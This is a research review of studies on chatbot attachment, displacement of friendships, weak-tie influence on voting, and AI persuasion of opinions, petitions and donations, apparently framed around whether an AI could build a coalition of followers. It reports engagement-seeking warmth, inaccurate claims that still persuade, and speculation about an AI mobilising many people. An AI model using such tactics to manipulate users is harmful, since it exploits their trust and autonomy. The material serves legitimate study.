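In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues from OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab asked 981 adults to talk with ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice of topic.

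Participants averaged 5.32 minutes a day, little more than the minimum, and this hardly changed over the four weeks. The heaviest user averaged almost 28 minutes a day, which would add up to 168 hours over a year, or two-thirds of the time an average person spends socialising.

Loneliness fell very slightly over the four weeks, and so did time with other people. Every participant used a chatbot, so the season or the holidays could explain both changes. Participants who talked for longer ended up lonelier, more emotionally dependent on the chatbot and less sociable, even after adjusting for their starting levels. The longer chats may not have caused this, since participants chose how long to talk and a bad month could have led them to talk more. Dependence averaged only 1.45 on a scale from 1 to 5 after the first week. Confiding did not seem to increase it, since participants assigned personal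 topics became slightly less dependent than those who chose their own.

Kirk and colleagues controlled how hard the AI tries to befriend the user, which Fang and colleagues mostly left alone. They used a steering vector, a pattern added to a model's internal activity that strengthens or weakens a particular behavior, to make five versions of one model, from cold and formal to very warm. Each of the 2,028 adults in their survey then talked with one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

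On a 100-point scale, participants found the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones in the first session, but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth. Signs of attachment grew, however. As the weeks passed, participants reported more sadness at the end of conversations, especially with the warm versions, even though they felt less and less understood. About 23% came to want the AI more while liking it less. Kirk and colleagues estimate that for every 23 people given a warm version instead of a cold one, one more person would show this pattern. Another 45% came to both like and want the AI more, which might also happen at the start of an ordinary friendship.

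Most of the rise in sadness came in the last week, when participants were about to lose daily access, so some of it may have been reluctance to end a routine. However, 44% of participants chose to say goodbye to the AI, and their odds of doing so were twice those of people who had talked with it only once. The month of conversations did not measurably improve their mental health or social lives.

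The trial also tested memory by giving some participants a model that could read their earlier chats and others one that couldn't. They noticed the difference easily, but memory had no effect on how much they liked the AI and made them only slightly more likely to see it as a friend. A warm manner had about five times as much effect on whether they saw it as a friend. Participants even thought warm versions with no memory were more personalised than cold ones. Four weeks may be too short for a shared history to matter, but on this evidence an AI can seem like a friend without remembering much.

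These trials involved very little contact. Kirk's participants talked with the AI for three and a half hours at most, a small fraction of the time Jeffrey Hall estimates even a casual friendship takes. Sadness when a chat ends probably reflects a much weaker attachment than friendship does. At ten minutes a day, a user would need more than three years to reach the 200 hours that Hall associates with close friends, and no trial has lasted nearly that long.

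A smaller trial found less attachment. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) had 183 people either chat with the companion app Replika or play word games for ten minutes a day for three weeks. Replika had no overall effect on loneliness or relationships. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reports that, four weeks after the trial, the word games were more habit-forming than Replika. However, the participants had not sought out a companion, and people who do might respond differently.

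*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Of these, 108 had stopped using it. Among those who continued, the share who described the chatbot as a supportive companion barely changed, from 40% to 42%. The people who had used it most intensively at the start were the most likely to keep using it. So attachment can last a year, but the study probably overstates how often it does, because users who had lost interest may have been less likely to answer the second survey.

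### Does an AI take a friend's place?

Romance is a useful comparison because it shows how one demanding new relationship affects the others. In a survey of 540 people, those in a romantic relationship had smaller support networks than single people, with nearly two fewer members, not counting the partner. Dunbar told The Independent that the most likely reason is the time a romance takes up. But about 9% of the respondents had an extra romantic partner, and their networks were no smaller than those of people with one. If time strictly limited the size of a network, theirs should have been smaller.

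Something that isn't a person can also crowd out friends. Dunbar describes a study of 38,000 Europeans over 50 in which people with about five friends, or about three volunteer activities, were the least likely to develop symptoms of depression. Either could make up for a lack of the other, but people with five friends and three activities did as badly as people with seven friends. Dunbar thinks this is because friends and activities use up the same social time.

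It is unclear where an AI would fit in the network layers. Someone who talks with it every day exceeds the weekly contact that Dunbar's innermost layer requires, but an AI doesn't have a friend's obligations to its user. That layer is also usually defined by whom people turn to in severe distress. 김 (2026), in *사람보다 네가 더 좋아"…AI에게 속마음 털어놓는 시대*, reports a recruitment firm's survey of 1,110 young Korean job seekers. Asked whom they go to first with a worry, 31% said a friend, 26% an AI, 18% family and 13% a partner. A worry may be much milder than severe distress, but about a quarter of this group said they go to an AI before anyone they know.

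The best evidence on displacement comes from an experiment in which Zhao and colleagues paid 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day, assigned at random. They blocked more than thirty assistants in the users' browsers. The two-week group became less lonely than the one-day group, by a tenth of a standard deviation, saw people in person more often, and worked no less. They were still less lonely two weeks after the ban ended.

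These effects are small, and knowing which group they were in could have influenced participants' answers. Among those who gave up AI for two weeks, 42% said their social lives had changed little or not at all. The result is still surprising because about 84% of participants used ChatGPT mainly for productivity. Some of those who gave up AI said they had asked friends, relatives or colleagues questions they would otherwise have asked an AI. Friendships need regular contact, and asking for help is one of the easiest reasons to get in touch. An AI might therefore weaken friendships even if no one becomes attached to it.

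For companion use, it is less clear which causes which. In the Character.AI study, heavier users spent less time with people in person, but Zhang and colleagues measured both in the same follow-up survey, so they can't tell which came first. Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, surveyed more than 2,000 adults in four countries several times over a year. People who felt less connected to others went on to use chatbots more for company. Greater use also predicted more loneliness on a single question about emotional isolation, but not on a broader measure of social connection. Most chatbot users report no change in their own loneliness. In Verasight's *For many users, AI chatbots don't affect loneliness* (2026), 45% of US adults reported no change, 10% an improvement and 5% a worsening, while the rest had never used a chatbot.

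Some people have a relationship with an AI alongside close human ones. *Large Language Lovers* (2026) describes married people who also have AI partners. One wife liked how happy the AI made her husband, but another participant's husband asked for the relationship to stop. Several participants said that confiding in the AI made them better company for other people. But a teenager quoted in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026) wrote that the chatbot "has made it harder for real people to meet my expectations." If that is common, an AI could displace friends by raising users' standards as well as by taking their time.

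### Sharing an AI with thousands of others

Being one of someone's five closest friends is valuable partly because so few people can be. An AI can give everyone the same attention, so users might value its attention less. No controlled study seems to have tested this, but a simple one could tell some users how many other people their AI talks with, then compare how attached they become with users who weren't told.

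The evidence so far comes from interviews. Wang et al. (2025), in *'My Dataset of Love'*, interviewed 12 people who were dating AIs, recruiting most of them through the Chinese social network Xiaohongshu. The interviewees could accept that the same algorithm served everyone and still feel that their own partner was unique. Half of them played romantic video games, in which thousands of players court the same character, so they may have been more used to sharing than most people. People who couldn't bear to share a partner would probably not have been dating an AI, so the study would have missed them.

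Some users like an AI because its attention isn't scarce. Participants in *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (2026) said that the AI was always available and that they didn't feel guilty about burdening it the way they would with a friend. In what psychologists call a parasocial relationship, a person feels close to someone who doesn't know them, such as a singer. Fans generally know that they share the singer with many others. The comparison is loose, because an AI replies and can remember its users, but it suggests that people can feel close to someone without expecting to be the only one.

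Members of a coalition might object for a different reason. Two people competing for the same post could each tolerate the AI's thousands of other conversations but still resent that it also advises their rival.

### Several AIs competing for one person

Most people who use chatbots try several. In *Who's Actually Using Chatbots in 2026?* (2026), a survey by the AI company Inflection AI, respondents had regularly used 4.2 chatbots on average. They used about 1.8 daily, but heavy users raise that average, and the median was one.

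Attachment seems to be even more limited. Young adults interviewed for *The Real Her?* (2025) often preferred one long-term AI companion, and those who talked with several usually stayed attached to one of them. Some found it as tiring to maintain relationships with several AIs as with several people, so mental effort may also limit how many AI relationships a person can keep. Talking with four AIs for ten minutes each per day would also take almost all of the 41 minutes an average person spends socialising, unless the time came from something else, such as television.

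If each person has room for only one or two close AIs, developers have a reason to compete for those places, and one way is to make the AI warmer. Kirk and colleagues scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that they became more relationship-seeking by almost one point a year on a ten-point scale. Developers often train models on people's reactions to single conversations, which is when a warm manner is most appealing. This strategy has a limit, because the warmest version in the trial put people off, but the typical 2025 model was only a little over halfway to the level that produced the most attachment.

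Developers can also make an AI hard to leave. In *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026), users describe companions that kept the relationship going with intensely emotional language. One user felt that her companion cared about her because it brought up small details she had mentioned days before. A rival AI would have none of those details, which should make her reluctant to switch.

However, it's not clear that a shared history keeps many users from leaving. Many people interviewed for *The Real Her?* said losing their chat records would not upset them much, and memory made little difference in Kirk's trial. If most users are like this, a rival with a more appealing manner could win them over within weeks, and an AI could lose thousands of relationships about as easily as it gained them.

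## How much influence do weak ties and brief contacts give people?

Relationships this easy to lose are mostly weak ties, and how useful those are depends on what people want from them. Acquaintances are good at passing on news. Brief contacts sometimes get people to vote but seldom change whom they vote for, and there is little evidence that they get anyone to take a serious risk.

### News and job leads

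The sociologist Granovetter (1973) argued in *The Strength of Weak Ties* that acquaintances spread news further than close friends do. The stronger the tie between two people, the more contacts they tend to share, so a rumour passed among close friends keeps reaching people who have already heard it. If someone tells ten people and each of them tells ten more, the rumour reaches 110 people when none of their circles overlap, but only 30 when eight of the ten people each friend tells have already heard it. Granovetter concluded that losing the average weak tie would limit the spread of news more than losing the average strong one.

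Granovetter had little data. Watts points out in *Weak Ties and the Origins of Network Science* that the famous paper has no formulas and only a handful of statistics. The best known come from 54 people who had found a job through a contact. At the time, 17% had been seeing that contact often, 56% occasionally and 28% rarely. But people have many more acquaintances than close friends, so most leads could come from acquaintances even if each close friend were more useful. According to MIT News, some researchers came to believe that strong ties are more useful in the job market, and called this the "paradox of weak ties".

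Rajkumar, Saint-Jacques and colleagues (2022), in *A causal test of the strength of weak ties*, tested this with experiments on LinkedIn, the professional networking site. LinkedIn's engineers had randomly varied how many of the new contacts it recommended to members were weak ties. Members who were recommended more weak ties formed more of them, so the researchers could compare their later job moves with those of members steered towards strong ties. The experiments covered more than 20 million people over five years, and in that time they formed 2 billion new ties and started 600,000 new jobs.

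Weak ties helped people change jobs more than strong ties did, but which weak ties helped most depended on how the researchers measured strength. When they measured it by the number of contacts two people shared, moderately weak ties helped most, with a peak at about ten shared contacts, according to MIT News. When they measured it by how much two people interacted, the weakest ties helped most. In less digital industries, strong ties were more useful than weak ones.

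In these experiments, a new connection could count as a "strong tie" if the two people shared many colleagues, even if they were not close friends. The results are therefore better evidence for Granovetter's point about overlapping circles than for any general advantage of distant relationships. There were more than 3,000 new ties for every new job, so the typical tie probably made no difference to anyone's career.

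### Getting people to vote

Voting is a useful test of influence because it takes some effort and public records show who did it. Bond, Fariss and colleagues (2012), in *A 61-million-person experiment in social influence and political mobilization*, studied every adult in the United States who opened Facebook on the day of the 2010 congressional elections. About 60 million saw a message encouraging them to vote, with an "I Voted" button and pictures of up to six friends who had already clicked it. Another 611,000 saw the message without the pictures, and 613,000 saw no message. The researchers then matched 6.3 million users to voting records.

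The message with faces raised turnout by 0.39 percentage points, with a 95% interval of about 0.06 to 0.72. The estimated effect without the faces was 0.00 points, give or take about 0.55. Few of the faces can have belonged to close friends. Judging by how often people interacted on Facebook, the average user had about 10 close friends there and 139 other friends. If Facebook had picked six of these 149 at random, about two-thirds of users would have seen no close friends. So seeing acquaintances' faces may be enough to remind people that others they know are voting.

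Close friends mattered more when the effect spread from one user to another. For each close friend who got the message with faces, a user became 0.224 percentage points more likely to vote. That is just outside the range that chance would usually produce (−0.181 to 0.174). Messages to other friends had no detectable effect on whether a user voted, though they made users very slightly more likely to click the button.

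Bond and colleagues estimate that the message produced 60,000 votes directly and another 280,000 through close friendships, which made up only 7% of those on the site. Both totals rest on very uncertain estimates. The researchers suspect that some of the influence came from friends talking face to face. In *Social influence and political mobilization*, Jones, Bond and colleagues (2017) repeated the experiment at the 2012 presidential election and again found a significant rise in voting, even though voters get many other reminders to vote in a presidential year.

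Haenschen (2016) ran two experiments in which Facebook posts tagged people by name and used social pressure to get them to vote. Turnout was 15.8 to 24.3 percentage points higher than in the control groups, roughly 40 to 60 times the effect of Facebook's own message. Simple encouragement to vote had no effect. In a third experiment, new or infrequent voters who only saw others being pressured were more likely to vote, but other people were not.

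Facebook users mostly tag people they know, so these posts combined a personal tie with the risk of looking bad in front of friends. Haenschen's results don't show how much each contributed. They suggest that a friend's request can have an effect that a general announcement lacks, though the effect would probably shrink if people were tagged every week.

### Changing people's minds

Changing whom people vote for is harder. In *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, Kalla and Broockman (2017) combined 40 field experiments on campaign contact and advertising and found an average effect of zero on people's choice of candidate. They also ran nine new experiments, which provided ten times as much statistical evidence on personal contact as all the earlier ones, and again found an average effect of zero. Most voters in a general election already know which party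 they prefer, so a canvasser can do little to change their choice.

Kalla and Broockman found two rare exceptions. Contact long before an election can change minds, but the effect fades before people vote. Campaigns can also succeed when a candidate holds unusually unpopular positions and the campaign invests heavily in finding persuadable voters. Kalla and Broockman report that the political organisation Working America ran early experiments in one state to identify these voters. Targeting them gained 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations than targeting based on polls and intuition would have.

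Online creators have more time to persuade people than canvassers do, because their followers may watch them for months and develop a parasocial relationship with them. For *How social media creators shape mass politics* (2025), Chmel, Kim and colleagues ran a field experiment with 4,716 Americans aged 18 to 45 from August to December 2024. They asked some participants to follow five progressive creators whose videos were mostly political, and others to follow five who made mostly apolitical videos with an occasional one about policy. A third group followed creators who avoided politics, and a control group got no recommendations.

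Few people watched much when they were only given a recommendation, so the researchers paid some participants $20 for each fortnightly quiz they passed about their creators' videos. These participants watched about 60 videos each over the whole period. The table compares them with the control group in January 2025. Standard errors are in brackets, and an estimate less than about twice its standard error could easily be due to chance.

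| Outcome | Political creators | Mostly apolitical creators | Non-political creators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberal political positions (standard deviations) | +0.10 (0.04) | +0.06 (0.04) | 0.00 (0.04) |
| Gave to a liberal cause (percentage points) | +9.2 (2.8) | +12.4 (2.9) | +6.3 (2.9) |
| Reported voting for Kamala Harris (percentage points) | +3.1 (2.3) | −3.0 (2.3) | −2.9 (2.3) |
| Political participation (standard deviations) | 0.00 (0.05) | −0.02 (0.06) | +0.07 (0.06) |

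The clearest effect was on giving, but participants weren't giving their own money. The researchers asked them how to divide $100 among charities and campaign groups, then paid out 50 randomly chosen answers. Participants whose creators avoided politics also became more likely to choose a liberal cause, so the political content may account for only part of the increase. The effects on opinion were small and less certain, especially after the researchers adjusted for the number of outcomes they tested. They found no effect on registering, voting or protesting, though turnout was unusually high that year, which left less room for an increase.

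Still, most campaigning doesn't achieve even small effects on opinion. Chmel and colleagues compare their results with those of an experiment that paid Fox News viewers to watch CNN for almost six hours a week for four weeks. Its effects were slightly smaller. About 140 political advertisements on Facebook or Instagram had almost no effect.

The mostly apolitical creators influenced policy views about as much as the political ones, although only 20% of their videos were political, compared with 77% of the political creators' videos. Participants also trusted the mostly apolitical creators more, and the researchers think this trust made each political video more persuasive. Consistent with this, the effects were larger among people who felt more connected to their creators, but people may also feel closer to a creator because they have come to agree with them.

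Followers who choose a creator probably feel closer to them than people who are paid to watch, so Chmel and colleagues may have underestimated a creator's influence on real fans. But fans can also object to being used for politics. Chmel and colleagues cite a study of Instagram influencers who suddenly became political after the Israel–Hamas conflict began. Their loyal followers then engaged with them less. Chmel and colleagues also cite a month-long experiment with college students that found no change in attitudes.

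Influencers with smaller followings may form closer bonds with their followers. In their *VoteLab Influencer Report*, Ó Cearúil, Pereda and colleagues (2023) found that Instagram influencers with fewer than 30,000 followers got more engagement per follower when they encouraged people to vote in the 2022 midterms. But engagement takes little effort, and the Facebook experiment shows that what gets people to click a button doesn't always get them to vote.

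### Acts that people won't take alone

People can pass on a piece of news after hearing it once, but many other things spread only when people see several of their contacts doing them. In *Complex Contagions and the Weakness of Long Ties* (2007), the sociologists Damon Centola and Michael Macy call the first kind a simple contagion and the second a complex one. A worker who strikes alone may be fired, but the risk falls as colleagues join. People also find unfamiliar ideas more credible, and unusual behaviour more acceptable, when several people adopt them.

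Weak ties lose much of their advantage when people join something only after several of their contacts have. An acquaintance in a distant group can bring news of a strike, but counts as only one person who has joined it. Suppose 10% of workers have joined a strike and each worker has ten contacts. If the strikers are scattered at random, 65% of workers have at least one contact on strike, but only 7% have three or more. If the strikers are concentrated in a few close-knit teams, each of their teammates may know several. Overlapping circles of contacts are therefore useful for organising a strike, although they waste effort when people spread a rumour.

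Centola tested the effect of overlapping social circles in *The spread of behavior in an online social network experiment* (2010). He placed 1,528 volunteers in online communities, gave each of them a few anonymous "health buddies", and notified them when a buddy joined a health forum. About 54% joined the forum in communities where the buddies' circles overlapped, compared with 38% where the links were random. Since the buddies were strangers, several weak contacts can evidently reinforce one another. But joining a forum is easy and safe, so the experiment is little evidence of whether strangers could persuade each other to do something dangerous.

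In the summer of 1964, American students volunteered to register Black voters in Mississippi, where they faced arrest, beatings and murder. In *Recruitment to High-Risk Activism* (1986), Doug McAdam compared the volunteers who went with those who were accepted but withdrew. Those who went were more likely to have close friends who were also going. This fits the idea that risky action depends on strong ties, although committed activists may simply have had more friends like themselves.

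A politician or popular creator with thousands of weak ties is still only one source to each of those people, and the same would probably be true of an AI running many instances. Repeating a request may not persuade people who are waiting to see their friends act. The Medici did get supporters who barely knew one another to turn out in 1434, but those supporters had marriages, loans and business at stake.

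### When small effects add up

An effect too small to notice in any one person can still matter across thousands of people. The table applies the estimates above to 10,000 people. Its figures hold only if the effects stay the same at that scale. That is doubtful for personal pressure, which depends on having enough people who know the voters.

| Contact | Outcome | Expected change per 10,000 people |
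|---|---|---|
| Facebook message with friends' faces | Voting | 39 more (6 to 72) |
| Facebook post tagging someone, with social pressure | Voting | 1,580 to 2,430 more |
| Typical campaign contact in a general election | Choice of candidate | About 0 |
| Political creators, followed for over four months | Reported vote for Harris | 310 more (between 140 fewer and 760 more) |

Each vote counts no matter who else votes, so even 39 can matter in a close election. George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes in 2000. With Working America's targeting, which adds 5.6 votes per 100 conversations, 10,000 conversations would add 560 votes. News is similar, because it may only need to reach one well-placed person. Small donations also add up without coordination.

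A strike is different, because if 39 workers out of 10,000 walked out, they would achieve little and might all lose their jobs. To get more people to join, an organiser with ties to everyone could tell each worker which of their friends had already committed, much as Facebook showed users which friends had voted. But some workers would have to commit before the organiser had any names to give, and the others would have to believe the organiser.

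## How much does an AI change the beliefs and actions of the people it talks with?

A ten-minute or so conversation with an AI can move people's stated views on a political issue by roughly 10 points on a 100-point scale, though most of the change fades within months. Trials with real petitions and donations show that an AI can also get people to act, at least when acting takes little effort or money. Researchers have hardly tested whether a long, friendly relationship makes an AI more persuasive than one good conversation does, although a coalition built on personal ties would depend on that added persuasiveness.

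### One conversation

In an early study from 2024, Costello, Pennycook and Rand found that talking with an AI durably reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories, and they checked again after two months. Costello and colleagues have since found that an AI can also talk people into such beliefs, as Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues report in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026).

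In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 76,977 British adults rate their agreement with political statements from 0 to 100, discuss an issue with one of 19 models, and rate the statements again. The conversations covered 707 issues and lasted nine minutes on average. Compared with a control group that had no persuasive conversation, they moved opinions by an average of 9.4 points. The most persuasive model, a March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, moved them by 11.8. Talking with a model was 41% to 52% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message it had written.

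People's choice of candidate is harder to influence than their opinion on a policy. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) had an AI argue for one of the two leading candidates in the American, Canadian and Polish elections of 2024 and 2025. The American experiment had more than 2,300 participants, and three rounds of messages moved their preferences by 2 to 3 points on a 100-point scale, according to Vargiu and Nai's (2025) commentary on the research, *AI chatbots can persuade voters*. The table shows how much more often people said they would vote for a candidate if the AI they had talked with supported that candidate rather than the rival.

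| Election | Candidate the AI supported | Difference in stated vote (percentage points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Kamala Harris | 3.1 | 1.8 to 4.4 |
| United States | Donald Trump | 2.2 | 1.0 to 3.4 |
| Canada | Mark Carney | 8.4 | 5.1 to 11.8 |
| Canada | Pierre Poilievre | 9.8 | 6.7 to 12.9 |
| Poland | Rafał Trzaskowski | 9.5 | 4.5 to 14.4 |
| Poland | Karol Nawrocki | 6.3 | 2.2 to 10.3 |

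These differences combine persuasion in both directions, because the comparison group heard the case for the other side. From before the conversation to after it, stated votes for Harris rose by 2.1 points and those for Carney by 5.0. These effects are still large for an election. Vargiu and Nai put the usual effect of political advertising below one point, and the average campaign contact in a general election has no effect on which candidate people choose. The American effects may be smaller because so many voters had already made up their minds about Harris and Trump. The AI moved support for a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs by more than 10 points.

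The 2026 trials by Hackenburg and colleagues compared AI with people who are good at persuading. British participants exchanged text messages with an AI or a human without being told which, and a control group chatted with an AI about something non-political. Ordinary people moved opinions on policy by 4.7 points, professional canvassers by 6.9, elite debaters (four of them world champions) by 8.3, and the AI by about 13. The debaters then spent eight hours practising against the AI and studying what it would have said in their place, which raised their effect to 9.7 points.

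The AI's advantage probably comes from how much information it can supply. Its replies averaged 294 words and took less than a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers made the AI write as briefly and slowly as a debater, it made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37, and did no better than the coached debaters. Typed conversation therefore suits an AI especially well, and a canvasser might do better on a doorstep.

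The claims did not have to be true to persuade people, and participants were hardly any more likely to suspect a persuader of lying when more of its claims were wrong. In the 2025 experiments, the researchers estimated that a system combining the most persuasive features would move opinions by 15.9 points, but that about 30% of its factual claims would be inaccurate, compared with 16% for the average set-up. The errors seem to be a by-product of making so many claims, since telling a model to invent facts did not make it more persuasive.

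### How much is left later

A month after talking with GPT-4o, participants in the 2025 experiments still held 36% to 42% of their original change in opinion. About a third of the effect in the American election experiment also remained after a month. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) found that changes in moral judgments lasted about two weeks, but only 47 people completed that follow-up.

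In the longest follow-up, most of the persuasive effect had faded. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues asked 2,782 of their participants for their opinions again, five to ten months after the conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, with a 95% interval of 0.4 to 3.3. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero.

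A 14-minute chat still had an effect after most of a year, which is remarkable. But a remaining effect of 2 points is of little use to a leader who needs support at a particular moment. An AI used to hold a coalition together would probably have to stay in touch with the members, which it can do far more cheaply than a canvassing team.

### What knowing the person adds

An AI that keeps in touch with people also collects facts about each of them. The evidence is mixed on whether these facts make it much more persuasive, as many people expect, and the largest study found only a small gain.

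In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) found a substantial effect on people's beliefs. They had 900 people debate online for about ten minutes against another person or GPT-4. Some opponents received six facts about the participant: gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation. Debating GPT-4 with these facts raised the odds of agreeing more with the opponent by 81%, compared with debating a person without them. This means that when the two were not equally persuasive, GPT-4 with the facts was more persuasive 64% of the time (1.81/2.81).

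Without the facts, GPT-4 raised the odds by only 22%, which could easily be due to chance. People who received the facts did no better than people who didn't. The gain from personalisation is somewhat uncertain, because the 95% interval for the 81% figure runs from 26% to 161%, and the difference between GPT-4 with and without the facts was only just statistically significant. The advantage over human opponents was also not significant on the topics people felt most strongly about.

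In their 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues tested personalisation in three ways. They gave some models the participant's initial opinion and reasons for it, trained others on conversations labelled with participants' views and personal details, and used a second model trained on such data to choose the most persuasive reply. On average these methods added 0.43 points (95% interval 0.22 to 0.64), and none added more than one point. The table compares this with other changes they tested.

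| Change | Gain in persuasion (points) |
|---|---|
| Giving or training the AI on facts about the person | 0.4 |
| Using ten times as much computing power to train the model | 1.6 |
| Telling the AI to rely on facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Having a second model choose the most persuasive reply (open models) | 2.3 |
| Using the March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 version | 3.5 |

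A simple instruction to use evidence therefore had about five times the effect of personal information, and the difference between two versions of GPT-4o had about eight times the effect. Those two versions were probably similar in size but had different post-training, the training that shapes a model's behavior after it has learned from a large body of text.

The length of the messages may explain why Salvi and colleagues found a larger gain. They limited GPT-4 to one or two sentences at each stage of the debate, so it had to choose its arguments carefully. In a longer conversation, an AI can offer so many arguments that some will probably suit almost anyone. People also reveal a lot about themselves as they talk, and even an AI without a profile can use that information. The difference could also be partly luck, since Salvi and colleagues divided 900 people among 12 conditions.

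Other trials mostly suggest that personalisation has a small effect. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) found in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* that customised messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. In Poland, Lin and colleagues told some AIs not to personalise their arguments, which made no detectable difference to how people said they would vote. It did weaken by 5.2 points the AI's effect on how likely Trzaskowski's supporters were to vote, so personalisation may do more to motivate supporters than to convert opponents. However, there was no similar result for Nawrocki's supporters.

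Some kinds of facts may also be more useful than others for persuading someone. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 study by Matz and colleagues in which ChatGPT matched messages to people's psychological profiles, such as their personality. These messages were more persuasive than generic ones and affected how much people were willing to pay or donate. But a few survey answers about personality tell an AI much less about someone than a year of conversations would.

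### From opinions to actions

A coalition needs people who will act, and people can agree with a statement in a survey without doing anything about it. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, measured action by asking British adults who had talked with an AI for about seven minutes to sign real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. To count as having signed, people had to go to a separate website, enter their name and email address, and agree to receive updates from the organisation. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI raised the share of people who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first trial and 19.7 in the second.

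The first trial also measured money and effort. Participants who had talked with the AI gave 8 pence more of a bonus payment to the organisation behind the petition than the control group did. They could also click on the screen up to 100 times to raise more money for it, but they made only 2.3 more clicks than the control group. The difference in clicks depended largely on one petition, about child poverty. Clicking is dull but takes little time, so the result is a reason to doubt that people would give up an evening because an AI asked them to.

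The AI that changed opinions most was not necessarily the best at getting people to act. The second trial compared eight strategies. Supplying information about the issue was among the best at changing opinions but the worst at producing signatures, adding 16.2 points. An AI that could combine all the strategies, including emotional appeals and helping people plan what to do, added 23.7 points. Across the strategies, the effect on opinions had no detectable correlation with the effect on signing. This is weak evidence that the two are unrelated, because there were only eight strategies and their effects on signing were fairly similar. But the first trial also found no correlation across 15 combinations of model and conversation type.

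The AI changed opinions mainly among people who did not yet support the petition, and increased signing mainly among those who already did. This suggests that an AI could mobilise an existing coalition more easily than recruit opponents into one.

An AI can also persuade people to give to charity. Hackenburg and colleagues compared Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 with 18 canvassers from a company that had raised funds for Save the Children for seven years. Participants could give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a neutral chat, talking to a canvasser raised the average gift by 6.6 pence and talking to the AI raised it by 21.3 pence. About four and a half months later, participants received another £1, and neither conversation had a detectable effect on how much of it they gave.

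The evidence on voting is weaker, because Lin and colleagues measured what people said they would do. American participants rated themselves about 2 points more likely to vote, on a 100-point scale, if the AI had supported their preferred candidate instead of the rival. The Canadian experiment found no such effect overall, and the Polish one found it only among one candidate's supporters. Many participants had already said they were 100% certain to vote, so their ratings could not rise. The Facebook experiments are better evidence on turnout because they used official voting records.

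People also seem to act on an AI's advice about their own lives. Akbulut and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Luettgau and colleagues in which people talked with an AI for 20 minutes and later reported following its advice on health, careers and relationships. But people may misreport what they did, and following advice they asked for is easier than doing something for someone else's cause.

### People who can walk away

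All the main trials of persuasion paid people to take part, so the AI did not have to win their attention. Participants in the 2025 experiments could have left after two exchanges and still been paid, yet they stayed for seven on average. That suggests they found the conversations interesting, but they had already agreed to take part in a study, whereas a voter who gets an unexpected message from a campaign's AI can ignore it.

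Nature Asia (2025) notes that an AI influenced participants in experiments by Lin and colleagues even though they knew it was trying to persuade them. Suspicion about an AI's motives may protect people more than knowing that it is trying to persuade them. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* found that ChatGPT was less able to correct people's misconceptions about economics when they thought it was politically biased. An AI that openly worked for one party might meet the same resistance.

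An existing relationship could help most with getting people to start a conversation, since an assistant or companion already has its user's attention every day. If a ten-minute chat has the same effect inside an app that people open anyway, regular contact could greatly increase an AI's influence without making any single conversation more persuasive. But someone who came for help with a recipe may not want to discuss a ballot measure, and could stop using an assistant that kept raising it.

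### Does a relationship make an AI more persuasive?

Relationships seem to make people more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that text messages between people who know each other can be unusually effective, while everyone in their own trials was talking to a stranger. Haenschen's Facebook posts, which named people in front of their friends, raised turnout far more than a general message did. To find out whether a relationship with an AI has a similar effect, researchers would need to separate the effects of repeated contact, memory and trust from those of a good argument.

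The month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues comes closest to testing the effect of repeated contact. It measured how much people relied on the AI, which included acting on its advice and wanting to discuss problems with it between sessions. Warm versions of the AI raised reliance by only 2.7 points on a 100-point scale compared with cold ones. People who discussed personal matters relied on it more than those who discussed government policy, and the gap grew from 7.2 points in the first week to 10.1 in the fourth. Repeated personal conversations may therefore make people more willing to take an AI's advice, although such conversations also give people more advice they can use.

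The same trial found one belief that changed after a month but not after a single conversation. People who talked with the warm versions every weekday became 4.9 points more inclined to believe that AI is conscious than people who talked with the cold ones. Among those who had only one conversation, the difference was 0.9 points, which could easily be chance. The comparison is suggestive, but Kirk and colleagues did not randomly assign people to have one conversation or a month of them. The people who had one conversation also took the final survey a month later, when any effect could have faded. The AI was not arguing for the belief, although the warm versions did describe emotions and experiences as if they had them.

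Giving an AI memory of the person it talks with has shown little effect so far. Akbulut and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, had 992 people discuss their relationships with an AI for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One version of the AI had no personal information, another received summaries of earlier conversations, and a third had a profile based on a long survey. People clearly noticed the personalisation, but it did not make them feel closer to the AI.

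Personalisation did not make people more willing to take advice either. After the first session, people using either personalised version said they were less likely to follow the AI's suggestions than people using the ordinary one. They may have found it intrusive that an AI they had just started using had so much information about them. However, the version with memory had no earlier sessions to draw on yet, so the difference in that group must have come from its instructions to personalise, or from chance. Willingness to follow advice then rose in all three groups over the five days, and the group with the survey profile largely caught up with the group using the ordinary version.

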